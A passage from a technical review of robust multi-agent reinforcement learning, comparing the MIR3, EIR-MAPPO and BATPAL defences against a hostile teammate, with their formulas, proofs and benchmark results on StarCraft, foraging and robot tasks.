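|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| MIR3 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| ERNIE | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.57 |
| M3DDPG | 0.41 | – | 2.16 |
| RoM-Q | 0.42 | 1.01 | 2.43 |
| ROMAX | 0.48 | – | 2.82 |

ROMAX took more than four times as long as undefended MADDPG in the rendezvous task, although Sun and colleagues measured an increase of only about 8% in simpler tasks. The time a defence adds evidently depends heavily on the task and the implementation.

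In the rendezvous task, ten robots start at random positions and have to gather in one place. The researchers transferred the policies straight from the simulator to ten small wheeled robots in an arena two metres square. MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than that of the next-best method. Undefended MADDPG failed completely, and under the other methods the adversary still misled one or more robots. The result is encouraging because the advantage held with real motors and noisy sensors, but this was one task, and the adversary had also learned its policy in the simulator. An adversary trained on the real robots might have done more harm.

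The experiments do not settle whether training with simulated adversaries is worthwhile. Three of the four methods compared with MIR3 (ERNIE, M3DDPG and ROMAX) prepare agents only for small deviations, and the experiments left out ARTS, RADAR and ROMANCE, which all train with adversaries inside the team. According to the MIR3 paper, methods with explicit adversaries may do better when few threats are possible, as in the warehouse where the crane is the main concern.

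### What MIR3's bound leaves out

The theoretical claim is that MIR3 maximises a lower bound on robustness. Let $J_0$ be the team's performance in normal play and $J_C$ its performance when the agents in set $C$ are hostile. Both include a small bonus for unpredictable actions. The claim is that

$$J_0(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_C\left[\min_{\hat{\pi}} J_C(\pi,\hat{\pi})\right] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t;a_t)\right)\right]$$

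The left side adds normal performance to performance under attack and averages over the sets of adversaries. A team can therefore have a high total and still perform disastrously when one particular member becomes an adversary.

The only reward on the right side is from normal play, because the proof drops the reward earned under attack. The bound can therefore be high even if the team is defenceless. Suppose both robots in the game with two doors always go left and earn 10. Their actions don't depend on their histories, so the mutual information is 0 and MIR3's training objective is as high as it can be. An attacker who sends one robot to the right still reduces the team's reward to 0. The bound holds in this case because the left side includes the 10 points from normal play.

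The proof also assumes that every history is equally likely when averaged over all possible sets of adversaries. This is unlikely to hold in StarCraft, where most imaginable sequences of observations almost never occur. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* acknowledges that the assumption may fail and that the bound can be loose. The derivation gives the mutual information a weight of 1, but the experiments use weights of 0.0005 or less. The researchers justify this difference as a change in the scale of the reward.

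The evidence for MIR3 is therefore almost entirely experimental, and its performance is sensitive to the choice of weight. On one StarCraft map, robustness improved as the weight rose to 0.0005. At higher weights, the agents could no longer use their histories properly, and performance collapsed both with and without an attack.

A stronger penalty would also conflict with watching teammates for signs of malice. An agent that notices a Stalker deserting and changes its tactics is letting its history influence its actions, which the penalty discourages. MIR3 agents can still react to some extent, and in the simulated rendezvous task they chased an adversary that ran away, though they had never trained with one. But because they train without traitors, the penalty gives them a reason to ignore the evidence they would need to recognise one.

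## EIR-MAPPO: acting on a belief about who is malicious

EIR-MAPPO trains agents to infer from what they have seen which teammate, if any, is malicious, whereas MIR3 discourages agents from reacting to what they have seen. Li and colleagues describe EIR-MAPPO in their ICLR 2024 paper on Byzantine failures. It combines two proposals from Lin and colleagues, letting any member turn hostile during training and having each agent estimate who has. Each agent's policy takes this estimate as an input, so agents practise both identifying a malicious teammate and responding to one. The KTH detectors raise an alarm, but the team isn't trained to respond to it.

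### Trusting or guarding

Suppose an agent must either trust a teammate or guard against it. Trusting earns the team a reward of 10 if the teammate is loyal and 0 if it is hostile, while guarding earns 6 either way. One teammate in ten is hostile.

A pure worst-case policy always guards and earns 6. An ex ante policy, which the designer optimises for the prior odds, always trusts and averages 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that knew each teammate's type would trust the loyal ones, guard against the hostile ones, and average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6.

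An agent with only a belief about its teammate can average between 9 and 9.6. If it thinks the teammate is hostile with probability $p$, trusting is worth $10(1-p)$ on average, which is less than the 6 from guarding once $p$ passes 0.4. So it should trust when $p$ is below 0.4 and guard when $p$ is above it.

Suppose the agent sees the teammate make one move before deciding, and that hostile teammates make an odd move 80% of the time and loyal ones 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an odd move raises the probability of hostility from 10% to 64%, so the agent guards. An ordinary move lowers it to about 2%, so the agent trusts. Its average reward rises to 9.3, and this increase is half of what it would get from knowing the teammate's type for certain.

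Weaker evidence may not help the agent at all. If hostile teammates made the odd move only 30% of the time, the agent's belief after seeing one would be exactly 40%, where trusting and guarding are equally good, so the average would be back at 9. An adversary that understands this has a reason to behave normally most of the time.

The threshold of 0.4 depends on the rewards. If guarding earned 9 instead of 6, the agent should guard once the probability of hostility passed 0.1. Designers of the KTH detectors have to choose a threshold themselves, whereas an EIR-MAPPO policy receives the belief as a number and learns from the team's rewards how to act on it.

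### A model with hidden types

At the start of each training episode, the simulator gives every agent a type, which stays the same until the episode ends. Agent $i$ is loyal if its type $\theta^i$ is 0 and adversarial if it is 1. At most one agent is adversarial, so a team of four has only five possible combinations of types, one in which everyone is loyal and four in which a single agent is adversarial.

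At each step $t$, agent $i$'s policy proposes an action $a^i_t$. If the agent is adversarial, an action $\hat{a}^i_t$ chosen by the adversary's policy replaces it:

$$\bar{a}^i_t = \begin{cases} a^i_t & \text{if } \theta^i = 0 \\ \hat{a}^i_t & \text{if } \theta^i = 1 \end{cases}$$

The next state and the team reward depend on $\bar{a}_t$, the actions the agents actually take. The adversary knows every agent's type, but it acts at the same time as the others, so it cannot see their actions before choosing its own.

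Li and colleagues call this model a Bayesian adversarial robust Dec-POMDP. If every type is 0, it is an ordinary Dec-POMDP. They describe M3DDPG as the case where every type is 1 but the shifts are small.

In the experiments, the whole team was loyal in half of the training episodes, and each member was the adversary in an equal share of the rest, or one episode in eight for a team of four. Attacks are presumably much rarer in real use, and this mismatch could badly distort an ex ante policy. If half the teammates in the trust-or-guard example were hostile during training, trusting would average only 5, so the agent would learn to guard every time. It would then earn 6 in deployment, where only one teammate in ten is hostile and trusting would average 9.

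The agent that watches for odd moves copes much better with the wrong prior. Its belief that a teammate is malicious starts at 50%, then rises to 94% after an odd move or falls to 17% after an ordinary one. It still guards in the first case and trusts in the second, so its average stays at 9.3. The prior would matter more if the evidence were less clear.

### Ex ante and ex interim policies

The prefix EIR stands for *ex interim* robust. An ex interim policy is optimal for the belief an agent has formed so far in the episode. Li and colleagues contrast it with the ex ante policies that they say earlier robust methods look for, among them RoM-Q and the methods that train with replaced team members. Leaving out some technical conditions, the two objectives are

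$$\text{ex ante:}\quad \max_{\pi(\cdot\mid H)}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat{\pi}(\cdot\mid H,\theta)} V_\theta(s)\Big]$$

$$\text{ex interim:}\quad \max_{\pi(\cdot\mid H,b)}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat{\pi}(\cdot\mid H,\theta)} V_\theta(s)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all the agents' types, and $V_\theta(s)$ is the total discounted team reward expected from state $s$ given those types. The loyal agents' policies are $\pi$, the adversary's policy is $\hat{\pi}$, $H$ stands for the agents' histories and $b$ for their beliefs. In both formulas, the adversary minimises the expected reward for each possible $\theta$, and the team maximises the average of the results over all $\theta$. The ex ante average uses the prior probabilities $p(\theta)$, and the ex interim average uses $p(\theta\mid H)$, the probabilities given what the agents have seen.

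The policy in the ex ante formula also receives the history, so the distinction is less sharp than it looks. In the trust-or-guard example, an agent that can use any rule based on what it has seen would guard after an odd move even if it were maximizing only the prior average, because doing so raises that average from 9 to 9.3. Against a given adversary, an ex ante policy with a good memory can therefore do everything a belief-based policy can.

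A practical reason to use an explicit belief is that it should be easier to learn. An agent trained only on the team reward has to learn that one teammate's retreat in the first few seconds is connected with a defeat much later. A belief network can be trained directly to identify the adversary, because the adversary's identity is known in simulation.

### Learning what to believe

To update its belief with Bayes' rule, an agent has to know how likely each action would be from a loyal teammate and from a hostile one. Deployed agents don't have access to the others' policies, so Li and colleagues train a recurrent neural network to estimate the updated belief.

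Write $b^i_j$ for agent $i$'s estimate of the probability that agent $j$ is hostile. After each training episode, the algorithm compares this with agent $j$'s true type $\theta^j$ and adjusts the network to reduce the binary cross-entropy:

$$-\theta^j \log b^i_j - (1-\theta^j)\log(1-b^i_j)$$

If agent $j$ was hostile, only the first term counts. An estimate of 0.64 then gives a loss of 0.45, and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. If agent $j$ was loyal, only the second term counts, and higher estimates give larger losses.

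This loss trains the network to output calibrated probabilities. If the teammate is hostile in 64% of the training episodes that give the network the same input, the average loss over those episodes is lowest when the network outputs 0.64. With enough training and a large enough network, its estimates would approach those of Bayes' rule.

But the frequencies come from a simulator in which half of all episodes include an adversary, and they reflect the behavior of one particular trained adversary. Unlike the KTH predictors, which learn only from loyal teams, this network learns to tell loyal teammates from the hostile ones in its training data, and a new kind of attacker might resemble neither.

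Each agent also forms its own belief from its own view of the battle. One Marine may have seen the traitor wander off while another has not, so the two may disagree about whom to rely on. The agents have to learn to handle such disagreements during training, because the method gives them no way to share information.

### A critic that knows what the agent suspects

The same situation can be worth very different amounts to a team depending on what its members believe. Li and colleagues therefore make the belief an input to the critic. Their rule for updating the values is the robust Harsanyi–Bellman equation. Part of the name comes from John Harsanyi, who introduced hidden types into game theory in 1967, and the rest from Bellman's equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow. For agent $i$, it is

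$$Q^i(s,\bar{a},b^i) = \max_{\pi}\min_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[R(s,\bar{a}) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\bar{a})\sum_{\theta}p(\theta\mid H'^i)\sum_{\bar{a}'}\bar{\pi}(\bar{a}'\mid H',b',\theta)\,Q^i(s',\bar{a}',b'^i)\Big]$$

The left side is the value of the joint action $\bar{a}$ in state $s$ when agent $i$ has belief $b^i$. On the right, $R$ is the immediate team reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. A prime marks the next step, so $H'^i$ and $b'^i$ are agent $i$'s history and belief after its next observation, while $H'$ and $b'$ are those of the whole team. The mixed policy $\bar{\pi}$ gives the probability of each next joint action $\bar{a}'$ when the hostile member's action comes from the adversary and everyone else's actions come from the loyal policies.

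Unlike an ordinary min-max update, this one sums over $\theta$, weighting each possible adversary by how strongly agent $i$ suspects it. Suppose that a step earns a reward of 1, that $\gamma$ is 0.9, and that the trust-or-guard decision comes next. If the agent's belief is then 10%, it will trust and expect 9, so the target for the current step is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. If its belief is 64%, it will guard and expect 6, so the target is 6.4. A critic that received only the state would have to output the same value for both beliefs.

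In practice, Li and colleagues build the method on MAPPO, whose critic estimates the value of a situation instead of the value of every joint action in it. The actors then learn from the advantage, which is how much better things went than the critic expected. (The loss that they print for training the critic has two signs the wrong way round. The usual loss is the square of $r + \gamma Q' - Q$, where $Q'$ is the value at the next step.)

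### An adversary that learns faster than the team

The policies improve by small steps along these gradients:

$$\nabla J^i = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta^i)\,\nabla\log\pi^i(a^i\mid H^i,b^i)\;Q^i(s,\bar{a},b^i)\big]$$

$$\nabla \hat{J}^i = \mathbb{E}\big[-\theta^i\,\nabla\log\hat{\pi}^i(\hat{a}^i\mid H^i,\theta)\;Q^i(s,\bar{a},b^i)\big]$$

Here $J^i$ is the expected team reward from agent $i$'s point of view, $\hat{J}^i$ is the adversary's objective when it controls agent $i$, and each gradient is with respect to the weights of the policy being updated. The first update makes actions that led to high values more likely, and the minus sign in the second makes such actions less likely for the adversary. The factors $1-\theta^i$ and $\theta^i$ switch the updates on and off. When the adversary controls agent $i$, the loyal policy's proposed action has no effect on the game, so the algorithm doesn't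 learn from it.

The adversary should learn faster than the team, so that the team always trains against something close to the worst case. This should also reduce the circling seen in the matching game. Li and colleagues found that speeding up the adversary with a higher learning rate needed a lot of tuning. In their matrix game, the adversary's learning could become unstable at a rate of 0.0005, and higher rates made the instability worse.

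They instead gave both sides the same learning rate and updated the team less often. The adversary learns in every round of training, while the team learns every tenth round in the matrix game and every fifth in the other two tasks. This is more stable but uses a lot of simulated play, because 80% or 90% of the rounds train only the adversary.

Li and colleagues also saved the version of the team that did best against the training adversary without losing reward in normal play. They therefore tested the best policies found during training, so the method could look good even if training had not converged. They advise against building the method on MADDPG, because its policies are deterministic and a team facing an adversary may need to randomise.

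### What the proofs cover

Li and colleagues prove that robust equilibria of both kinds exist when there are finitely many agents, states, observations and actions, and policies can be stochastic. They also prove that repeatedly applying the Harsanyi–Bellman update converges to a single set of values if agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and only finitely many beliefs are possible.

A third result is that, under demanding assumptions, the policies themselves converge to an ex interim equilibrium with probability 1. One assumption is that there is a globally stable equilibrium, which learning would approach from any starting point. This assumes much of what a designer would like to know. Another is that learning rates shrink over time, and that the ratio of the team's rate to the adversary's falls to zero. The theorem does not apply to the experiments, which used fixed rates and a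 fixed schedule of updates.

Li and colleagues' central claim is that ex interim policies do at least as well as ex ante ones against a worst-case adversary, whatever the true types are. They prove this only as time goes to infinity. If every possible type has a prior probability above zero, an agent that applies Bayes' rule exactly will eventually become certain who the adversary is. It can then play the best policy for the true types, so no ex ante policy can do better.

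An early draft of the paper claimed this advantage at every time step, for policies that would remain optimal even if the agents learned everyone's true type. The draft also uses "ex interim" for the policies that the published version calls ex ante. The trust-or-guard example shows why the claim can't hold for agents who don't know the types. At the first step, before any evidence, an agent has to treat loyal and hostile teammates the same way, so its choice will be wrong for one of them.

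Even the weaker claim is of limited help, because the advantage it guarantees comes late in an episode. StarCraft battles are short, and a team may lose one before its members are sure who is malicious. The training objective also gives almost no weight to distant rewards. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Li and colleagues used in StarCraft, a reward 50 steps away gets 8% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 100 steps away gets 0.6%.

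The proof also relies on evidence accumulating. An adversary that imitates a loyal member gives its teammates no evidence, and in some tasks a single betrayal at the right moment is enough to ruin the result. Training offers some protection, because the simulated adversary controls its agent from the first step and may learn to wait if waiting works better. The team would then practise against late betrayals, which should also help against an attacker who takes over a member halfway through an episode.

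### Three tasks that a team can do one member short

The first test is a matrix game in which two agents choose actions at the same time for 100 rounds. In one state they succeed by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different ones. The game closely resembles the one with two doors. Each success earns one point, and the most a team can count on under attack is 50, which is what it would get on average by guessing.

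With that scoring, and if agents can tell whether the last round succeeded, a simple calculation shows how much a belief could be worth here:

| Agent's policy | Reward with a loyal partner | Reward with a worst-case partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the agreed convention | 100 | 0 |
| Always choose at random | 50 | 50 |
| Follow the convention until it fails, then choose at random | 100 | 49.5 |

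The third policy loses one round to find out who its partner is and guesses in the other 99. It gets nearly the best score in both columns because the evidence is so clear and so many rounds remain. If an adversary is present in half of all episodes, the first two policies both average 50 and the third averages about 75.

The second task is Level-Based Foraging, with four agents on a 12 × 12 grid. Li and colleagues switched off collisions so that an adversary could not block the others. This keeps the test focused on misleading behaviour, but it excludes the kind of sabotage that did so much damage in Phan and colleagues' factory.

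The third is a StarCraft battle of four Marines against three. With one traitor, it is effectively the standard three-against-three map plus a unit that tries to fool its teammates. Li and colleagues put the highest reward achievable under attack at 1.0 in the foraging task and 20 in StarCraft, the usual maximum scores for these benchmarks. Three loyal agents can therefore complete either task without the fourth. On a map like 2s3z, where a traitor takes away one of only two Stalkers, no defence could be expected to come so close to a full score.

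Li and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds. They then froze the policies and the belief networks and trained a new adversary against each member in turn, which gives 10 attacks in the matrix game and 20 in each of the other tasks.

They also tried three other kinds of threat:

- an agent that acts at random;
- false observations, with noise of at most 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 in each value that one agent observes;
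- attackers transferred from another method, having learned to exploit a different team.

The methods for comparison were MADDPG, M3DDPG, ordinary MAPPO and RMAAC, which its designers made to withstand false observations.

### Results against attackers

Against adversaries trained to exploit it, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest achievable reward in all three tasks and clearly outperformed the other methods. It also did about as well as ordinary MAPPO in normal play, which is a strong result because earlier defences often lost some performance there. Li and colleagues report the scores only in charts, without individual figures.

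Averaged over all threat types, EIR-MAPPO's reward was 5.81% higher than the baselines' in the matrix game, 5.88% higher in the foraging task and 25.45% higher in StarCraft. Li and colleagues don't say whether they compared it with the best baseline or the average one. They attribute some of the baselines' good results in the matrix game to luck, because a team and an attacker that both play fixed actions sometimes happen to match.

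These averages probably reflect how well a team handles ordinary trouble more than how well it resists determined attackers. Li and colleagues count 11 attacks in their conference slides, which fits one trained attacker for each of the seven versions tested, plus the random agent and the three levels of noise. If so, six of the 11 attacks on any given team came from attackers trained against other teams.

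Recordings of the StarCraft battles show that a traitor can do more harm than just leaving the fight. Against MADDPG and M3DDPG, it walked downwards and drew two teammates out of the fight, leaving the last one to face three enemies. MAPPO and RMAAC teams failed to use basic tactics when under attack. EIR-MAPPO's Marines concentrated their fire, and when two of them were badly hurt, they stepped back while a healthy one moved forward to shield them. These behaviors fit the scores, but a few recordings can't prove that the agents generally act this way.

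EIR-MAPPO also withstood false observations, although it never trained with them. Li and colleagues explain that a false observation can harm the team only by making the victim act badly, and the team has already trained with members who act badly. RMAAC withstood false observations but failed when an attacker controlled an agent's actions.

### How much the belief contributes

Two of the seven versions help isolate the value of the belief. EAR-MAPPO (ex ante robust MAPPO) trains against the same kind of adversary but has no belief network. True Type receives the agents' real types instead of inferring them.

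EIR-MAPPO did better than EAR-MAPPO against trained attackers and matched True Type. In StarCraft, EAR-MAPPO's Marines sometimes retreated sensibly but split their fire between two enemies. In one battle, the traitor moved forward and two Marines at half health retreated as if it were coming to help. A third Marine, with little health left, was still within the enemy's range and died at once. If the two Marines had suspected the traitor, they would have had a reason to stay.

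The match with True Type suggests that perfect knowledge of the adversary's identity would have added little in these tasks. The belief network may have identified the adversary very quickly, or the team may have done well without being sure, for example by never relying heavily on any one member. Li and colleagues report rewards but not how often or how soon the network was right, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

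The comparison with EAR-MAPPO may also overstate the benefit of the belief. According to the published settings, the actors in all the MAPPO-based methods were feed-forward networks, which have no memory, and only the belief network was recurrent. If the actors saw just the current observation, EAR-MAPPO's agents could not have remembered that a teammate deserted ten steps earlier. Some of EIR-MAPPO's advantage would then come simply from having a memory. Testing it against an EAR-MAPPO team with recurrent actors would show how much the explicit belief adds.

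EIR-MAPPO trains agents only against an adversary that tries to minimise the team reward. Kazari and Dán object that this leaves agents unprepared for members with other aims, who may behave quite differently from anything the belief network has learned to recognise. In 2026 they retested EIR-MAPPO against such adversaries.

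## BATPAL: preparing for adversaries with unknown aims

EIR-MAPPO's agents learn to recognise and resist a traitor that minimises the team reward. Kazari and Dán's ICLR 2026 method, BATPAL (Bayesian Type-Partitioned Adversarial Learning), keeps the belief network but trains the team against several adversaries that differ in how much harm they do.

Kazari and Dán start from three weaknesses of training against a single worst-case adversary. One is that a real adversary may want something other than a low team reward. A thief might take over a delivery robot just to steal its cargo, and a broken robot has no aim. A team prepared only for sabotage may guard against moves that these robots never make.

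Training can also settle on a weak adversary. The algorithm improves the adversary in small steps and gets stuck when no small step makes it more harmful, even if a very different policy would do much more damage. Finally, agents that meet only one adversary may learn its habits. They can then receive less reward against an unfamiliar adversary than the minimum that a min-max policy should guarantee in theory.

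### A type for every private goal

In EIR-MAPPO's model, an agent's type is either 0 (loyal) or 1 (adversarial), whereas in BATPAL's it can be any number from 0 to 1. Each number stands for a private reward function. An agent of type 0 aims for a high team reward, an agent of type 1 aims for a low one, and the numbers in between stand for all other goals. These numbers are only labels, so an agent of type 0.5 isn't half hostile. As before, the type stays the same for the whole episode, and at most one member is adversarial.

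The aim is to find a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs at each point in the episode, and agents update those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

Kazari and Dán score a team by its Bayesian regret. If $\rho$ is the adversary's policy and $V(\pi,\rho)$ is the expected discounted reward of a team with policy $\pi$, the regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\rho) - V(\pi,\rho)\Big]$$

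The average is over the possible victims and types. For each adversary, the expression compares the team's reward with what the team could have earned by preparing for that adversary alone.

Suppose a saboteur and a selfish member are equally likely, and a team can learn one of two policies (the numbers are invented):

| | Reward with a saboteur | Reward with a selfish member | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
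| Best possible for each adversary | 11 | 16 | 0 |
| Always on guard | 11 | 12 | 2 |
| Adapts to its belief | 10 | 15.5 | 0.75 |

A designer who considers only the worst case would choose the first policy, because it guarantees 11 points instead of 10. Minimising regret leads to the second policy, which scores one point less with the saboteur but 3.5 points more with the selfish member.

### Sorting adversaries by the harm they do

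Nobody can train a team against every possible reward function, so Kazari and Dán sort adversaries into a few groups. Teammates can't see each other's private rewards, but they can see how well the team does, so the groups are based on how much damage an adversary does to a fixed reference team trained without adversaries.

Let $V_{\max}$ be the reference team's expected reward when everyone is loyal, $V_{\min}$ its reward when the victim does its worst, and $V$ its reward with the adversary in question. The adversary's severity is the share of the possible loss that it inflicts:

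$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

If the best value is 20, the worst is 10 and the team earns 14, the severity is 6/10, or 0.6. With four levels of equal width, this adversary belongs to level 3, which covers severities above 0.5 and up to 0.75.

No level is empty, at least when agents can see the full state. An adversary can follow the worst-case policy with probability $\alpha$ at each step and the loyal policy otherwise. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the reference team's reward falls continuously from 20 to 10, so it passes through every level.

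On 2s3z, Kazari and Dán set the best discounted reward to 15.3 and the worst to 4, which makes each level about 2.8 points wide. They use the same worst value for every victim, although their definition gives each victim its own worst value. If a hostile Zealot can do less harm than a hostile Stalker, the Zealot may be unable to reach level 4.

Sorting by harm is useful only if adversaries at different levels also behave differently. There is some evidence for this in the group's earlier work on detectors, where Kazari and colleagues found that more harmful attacks were generally easier to notice. Kazari and Dán also prove a lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two adversaries' policies. If no single reward is larger than 1 in size, the average divergence per step is at least

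$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{2}\,(V_1-V_2)^2$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the rewards that the reference team earns with each of them. With their discount factor of 0.99, a difference of 5 points guarantees a divergence of only 0.00125. Teammates would need a very long episode to notice a difference that small, so the earlier experiments are better support for the idea than the proof.

Adversaries at the same level can also have little in common. In Lin and colleagues' StarCraft experiment, a Stalker that acted at random lost its team 8.90 points, and the worst-case deserter lost it 10.61. By these figures, the random Stalker has a severity of 0.84, which puts it in level 4 with the deserter. BATPAL trains against only one adversary per level, so it would prepare for the random Stalker by training against a saboteur. Kazari and Dán see much the same problem in earlier methods.

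### What the regret bound guarantees

Suppose a team has trained for the worst adversary at level $k$ of $K$, and knows which member is the victim. Kazari and Dán prove that its regret with any adversary at that level is at most

$$\frac{k}{K}\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$$

For the adversary at level 3 of 4, the bound is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. At level 1 of 4, it is 2.5. With a single level, which amounts to ordinary min-max training, it is 10.

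Level 3 is defined so that the reference team earns at least 12.5 with any adversary at that level. The policy with the best worst case there must therefore also guarantee at least 12.5. No team can earn more than 20, so the gap can't exceed 7.5.

But the reference team, which has no defence, also earns at least 12.5, so it satisfies the same bound. Its regret is at most 6 against the adversary that held it to 14. The bound therefore doesn't show that BATPAL's training makes a team any safer than ordinary training.

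The proof also doesn't apply to BATPAL's final policy. It assumes that agents see the full state and that the team has trained for one known victim and level. The final policy has to work for every victim and level, and its agents start each episode without knowing which they face.

### Training one adversary per level

For each severity level, BATPAL looks for the adversary that does the most harm to the current team. An adversary's severity depends on how it does against a reference team that never changes, so it has to play with both teams. At level 3 in the example, it tries to minimise the current team's reward while keeping the reference team's between 12.5 and 15.

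If $V_1$ is the current team's reward, $V_0$ the reference team's, and $l$ and $h$ the limits of the level, the adversary minimises

$$V_1 - \lambda\log(V_0-l) - \lambda\log(h-V_0)$$

The two logarithms act as barriers because the penalty grows without limit as $V_0$ approaches either end of the range. In the middle, at 13.75, their effects cancel. When $V_0$ is 12.6, with the weight of 0.1 that Kazari and Dán used in StarCraft, a small rise in the reference team's reward is worth almost as much to the adversary as an equal fall in the current team's. If the adversary leaves its range, the algorithm ignores the current team until the adversary is back inside.

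One round of training then goes as follows:

1. The simulator draws a type, which is either "no adversary" or a victim and a severity level.
2. The current team plays a batch of episodes with that adversary. Each loyal agent's policy receives the output of a recurrent belief network, which estimates who the victim is and how severe the attack is.
3. If there is an adversary, it also plays a batch of episodes with the reference team.
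4. The algorithm updates the belief network using the true types, the team using the first batch, and the adversary using both.

A team of five with four levels has 21 possible types, and Kazari and Dán give them all the same probability. Taken literally, this means the team would train without an adversary in only one round out of 21. Elsewhere, they count having no adversary as one type alongside the four levels, which would mean one round in five has no adversary.

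Kazari and Dán prove that an exact version of the adversary's search converges, with high probability, to a point where no small change helps the adversary. That version needs very small steps and very many episodes. The proof doesn't cover the practical version, which clips its updates as MAPPO does. Neither version is guaranteed to find the most harmful adversary in a level, and Kazari and Dán acknowledge that local optima remain a problem.

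The training schedule may make this problem worse. In theory, the adversary should learn at least as fast as the team. The two sides have the same learning rate, but each round updates at most one of the four adversaries, while the team learns in every round. In EIR-MAPPO, Li and colleagues instead updated the team less often than the adversary.

### Results on 2s3z

Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL with four levels on 2s3z, the larger StarCraft map MMM, a foraging task with five agents, and Spread, a particle environment where three agents must cover landmarks. They compared it with plain MAPPO and three robust methods. EIR-MAPPO amounts to BATPAL with a single level. Gen-Maxmin, by Liu and colleagues (2024), trains against an adversary that harms the team as much as it can half the time and cooperates otherwise. RAP, by Vinitsky and colleagues (2020), trains against a population of adversaries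 that all minimise the team reward.

For each attack, another defender, Known Type, trained against that adversary and was given its type, so its results show roughly how well a team could do.

Four of the ten test adversaries came from BATPAL's own training, one per level. Three came from training EIR-MAPPO, Gen-Maxmin and RAP. The last three were new to all the methods and came from the group's research on detectors. ACT minimises the team reward, while DYN-1 and DYN-2 also try to look normal, DYN-2 more so than DYN-1. Each adversary controlled every member in turn for 50 episodes, which makes 250 battles per attack on 2s3z. These are the win rates there:

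| Adversary | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO | Known Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Severity 1 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Severity 2 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Severity 3 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Severity 4 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| From EIR-MAPPO | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
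| From Gen-Maxmin | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| From RAP | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| ACT | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| DYN-1 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| DYN-2 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

At severity 4, BATPAL wins 70% of its battles, close to the 73% won by the defender trained against exactly this adversary. EIR-MAPPO wins 7% and MAPPO wins none. Lin and colleagues' study left unclear whether any defence could help much on this map, but here a prepared team still wins most of its battles, at least on average over the five possible victims.

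The win rates in Dán's slides from October 2025 probably also come from the ACT results, since those for MAPPO, EIR-MAPPO and the oracle all match ACT on 2s3z. If the slides showed an early version of BATPAL, its win rate there has since doubled from 36% to 72%.

Kazari and Dán describe the results as almost no regret. That description is fair for ACT and severity 4, but less so for severity 2, where Known Type wins 94% of the time and BATPAL 55%, or for DYN-1, where the gap is 31 points. BATPAL falls furthest behind Known Type mostly on milder or better-disguised attacks, perhaps because these give the belief network less evidence.

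They also tested ROMANCE on this map, using its published models. It won 97% of normal games, but only 23% at severity 1 and between 5% and 8% under the other attacks they tried. They note that the comparison is unfair to ROMANCE, which was built for attackers with a limited budget.

### Results across the four tasks

Averaging the published scores over all ten adversaries gives a broader comparison:

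| Task | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO | Known Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, win rate | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| MMM, win rate | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Foraging, rescaled reward | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Spread, rescaled reward | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

BATPAL scores highest among the practical methods in every task, and it does at least as well as MAPPO when nobody attacks. The foraging scores are rescaled so that 0 stands for a reward of 0.40 and 1 for a reward of 0.74, which makes the gaps between methods look larger than they are. At severity 4, for example, EIR-MAPPO scores 0.00 and BATPAL scores 0.35, but their rewards are 0.40 and about 0.52.

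Li and colleagues found that EIR-MAPPO matched MAPPO in normal play, but in this foraging task without an adversary, it scores 0.59 compared with MAPPO's 0.97. In Spread, MAPPO also does better on average under attack. Kazari and Dán used EIR-MAPPO's original code, so either the method's performance depends heavily on the task or it needed more tuning.

BATPAL has the best score of the practical methods in 29 of the 40 combinations of task and attack. Its 11 defeats are easier to interpret by the origin of the adversary:

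| Origin of the adversary | Tests | BATPAL best |
|---|---|---|
| BATPAL's own training | 16 | 12 |
| Training of the three rival methods | 12 | 6 |
| ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2 | 12 | 11 |

The last group is the fairest test, because no method had trained with these adversaries, and BATPAL does very well there. The middle group fits less well with the claim that BATPAL "almost always" beats rival methods even when they face the adversary they trained with, since it does so in seven of 12 cases. Gen-Maxmin beats BATPAL in this comparison in three of the four tasks, including 2s3z (0.64 against 0.50) and the foraging task (0.68 against 0.38). A designer who knew what the attacker would do could therefore do better with a specialised defence.

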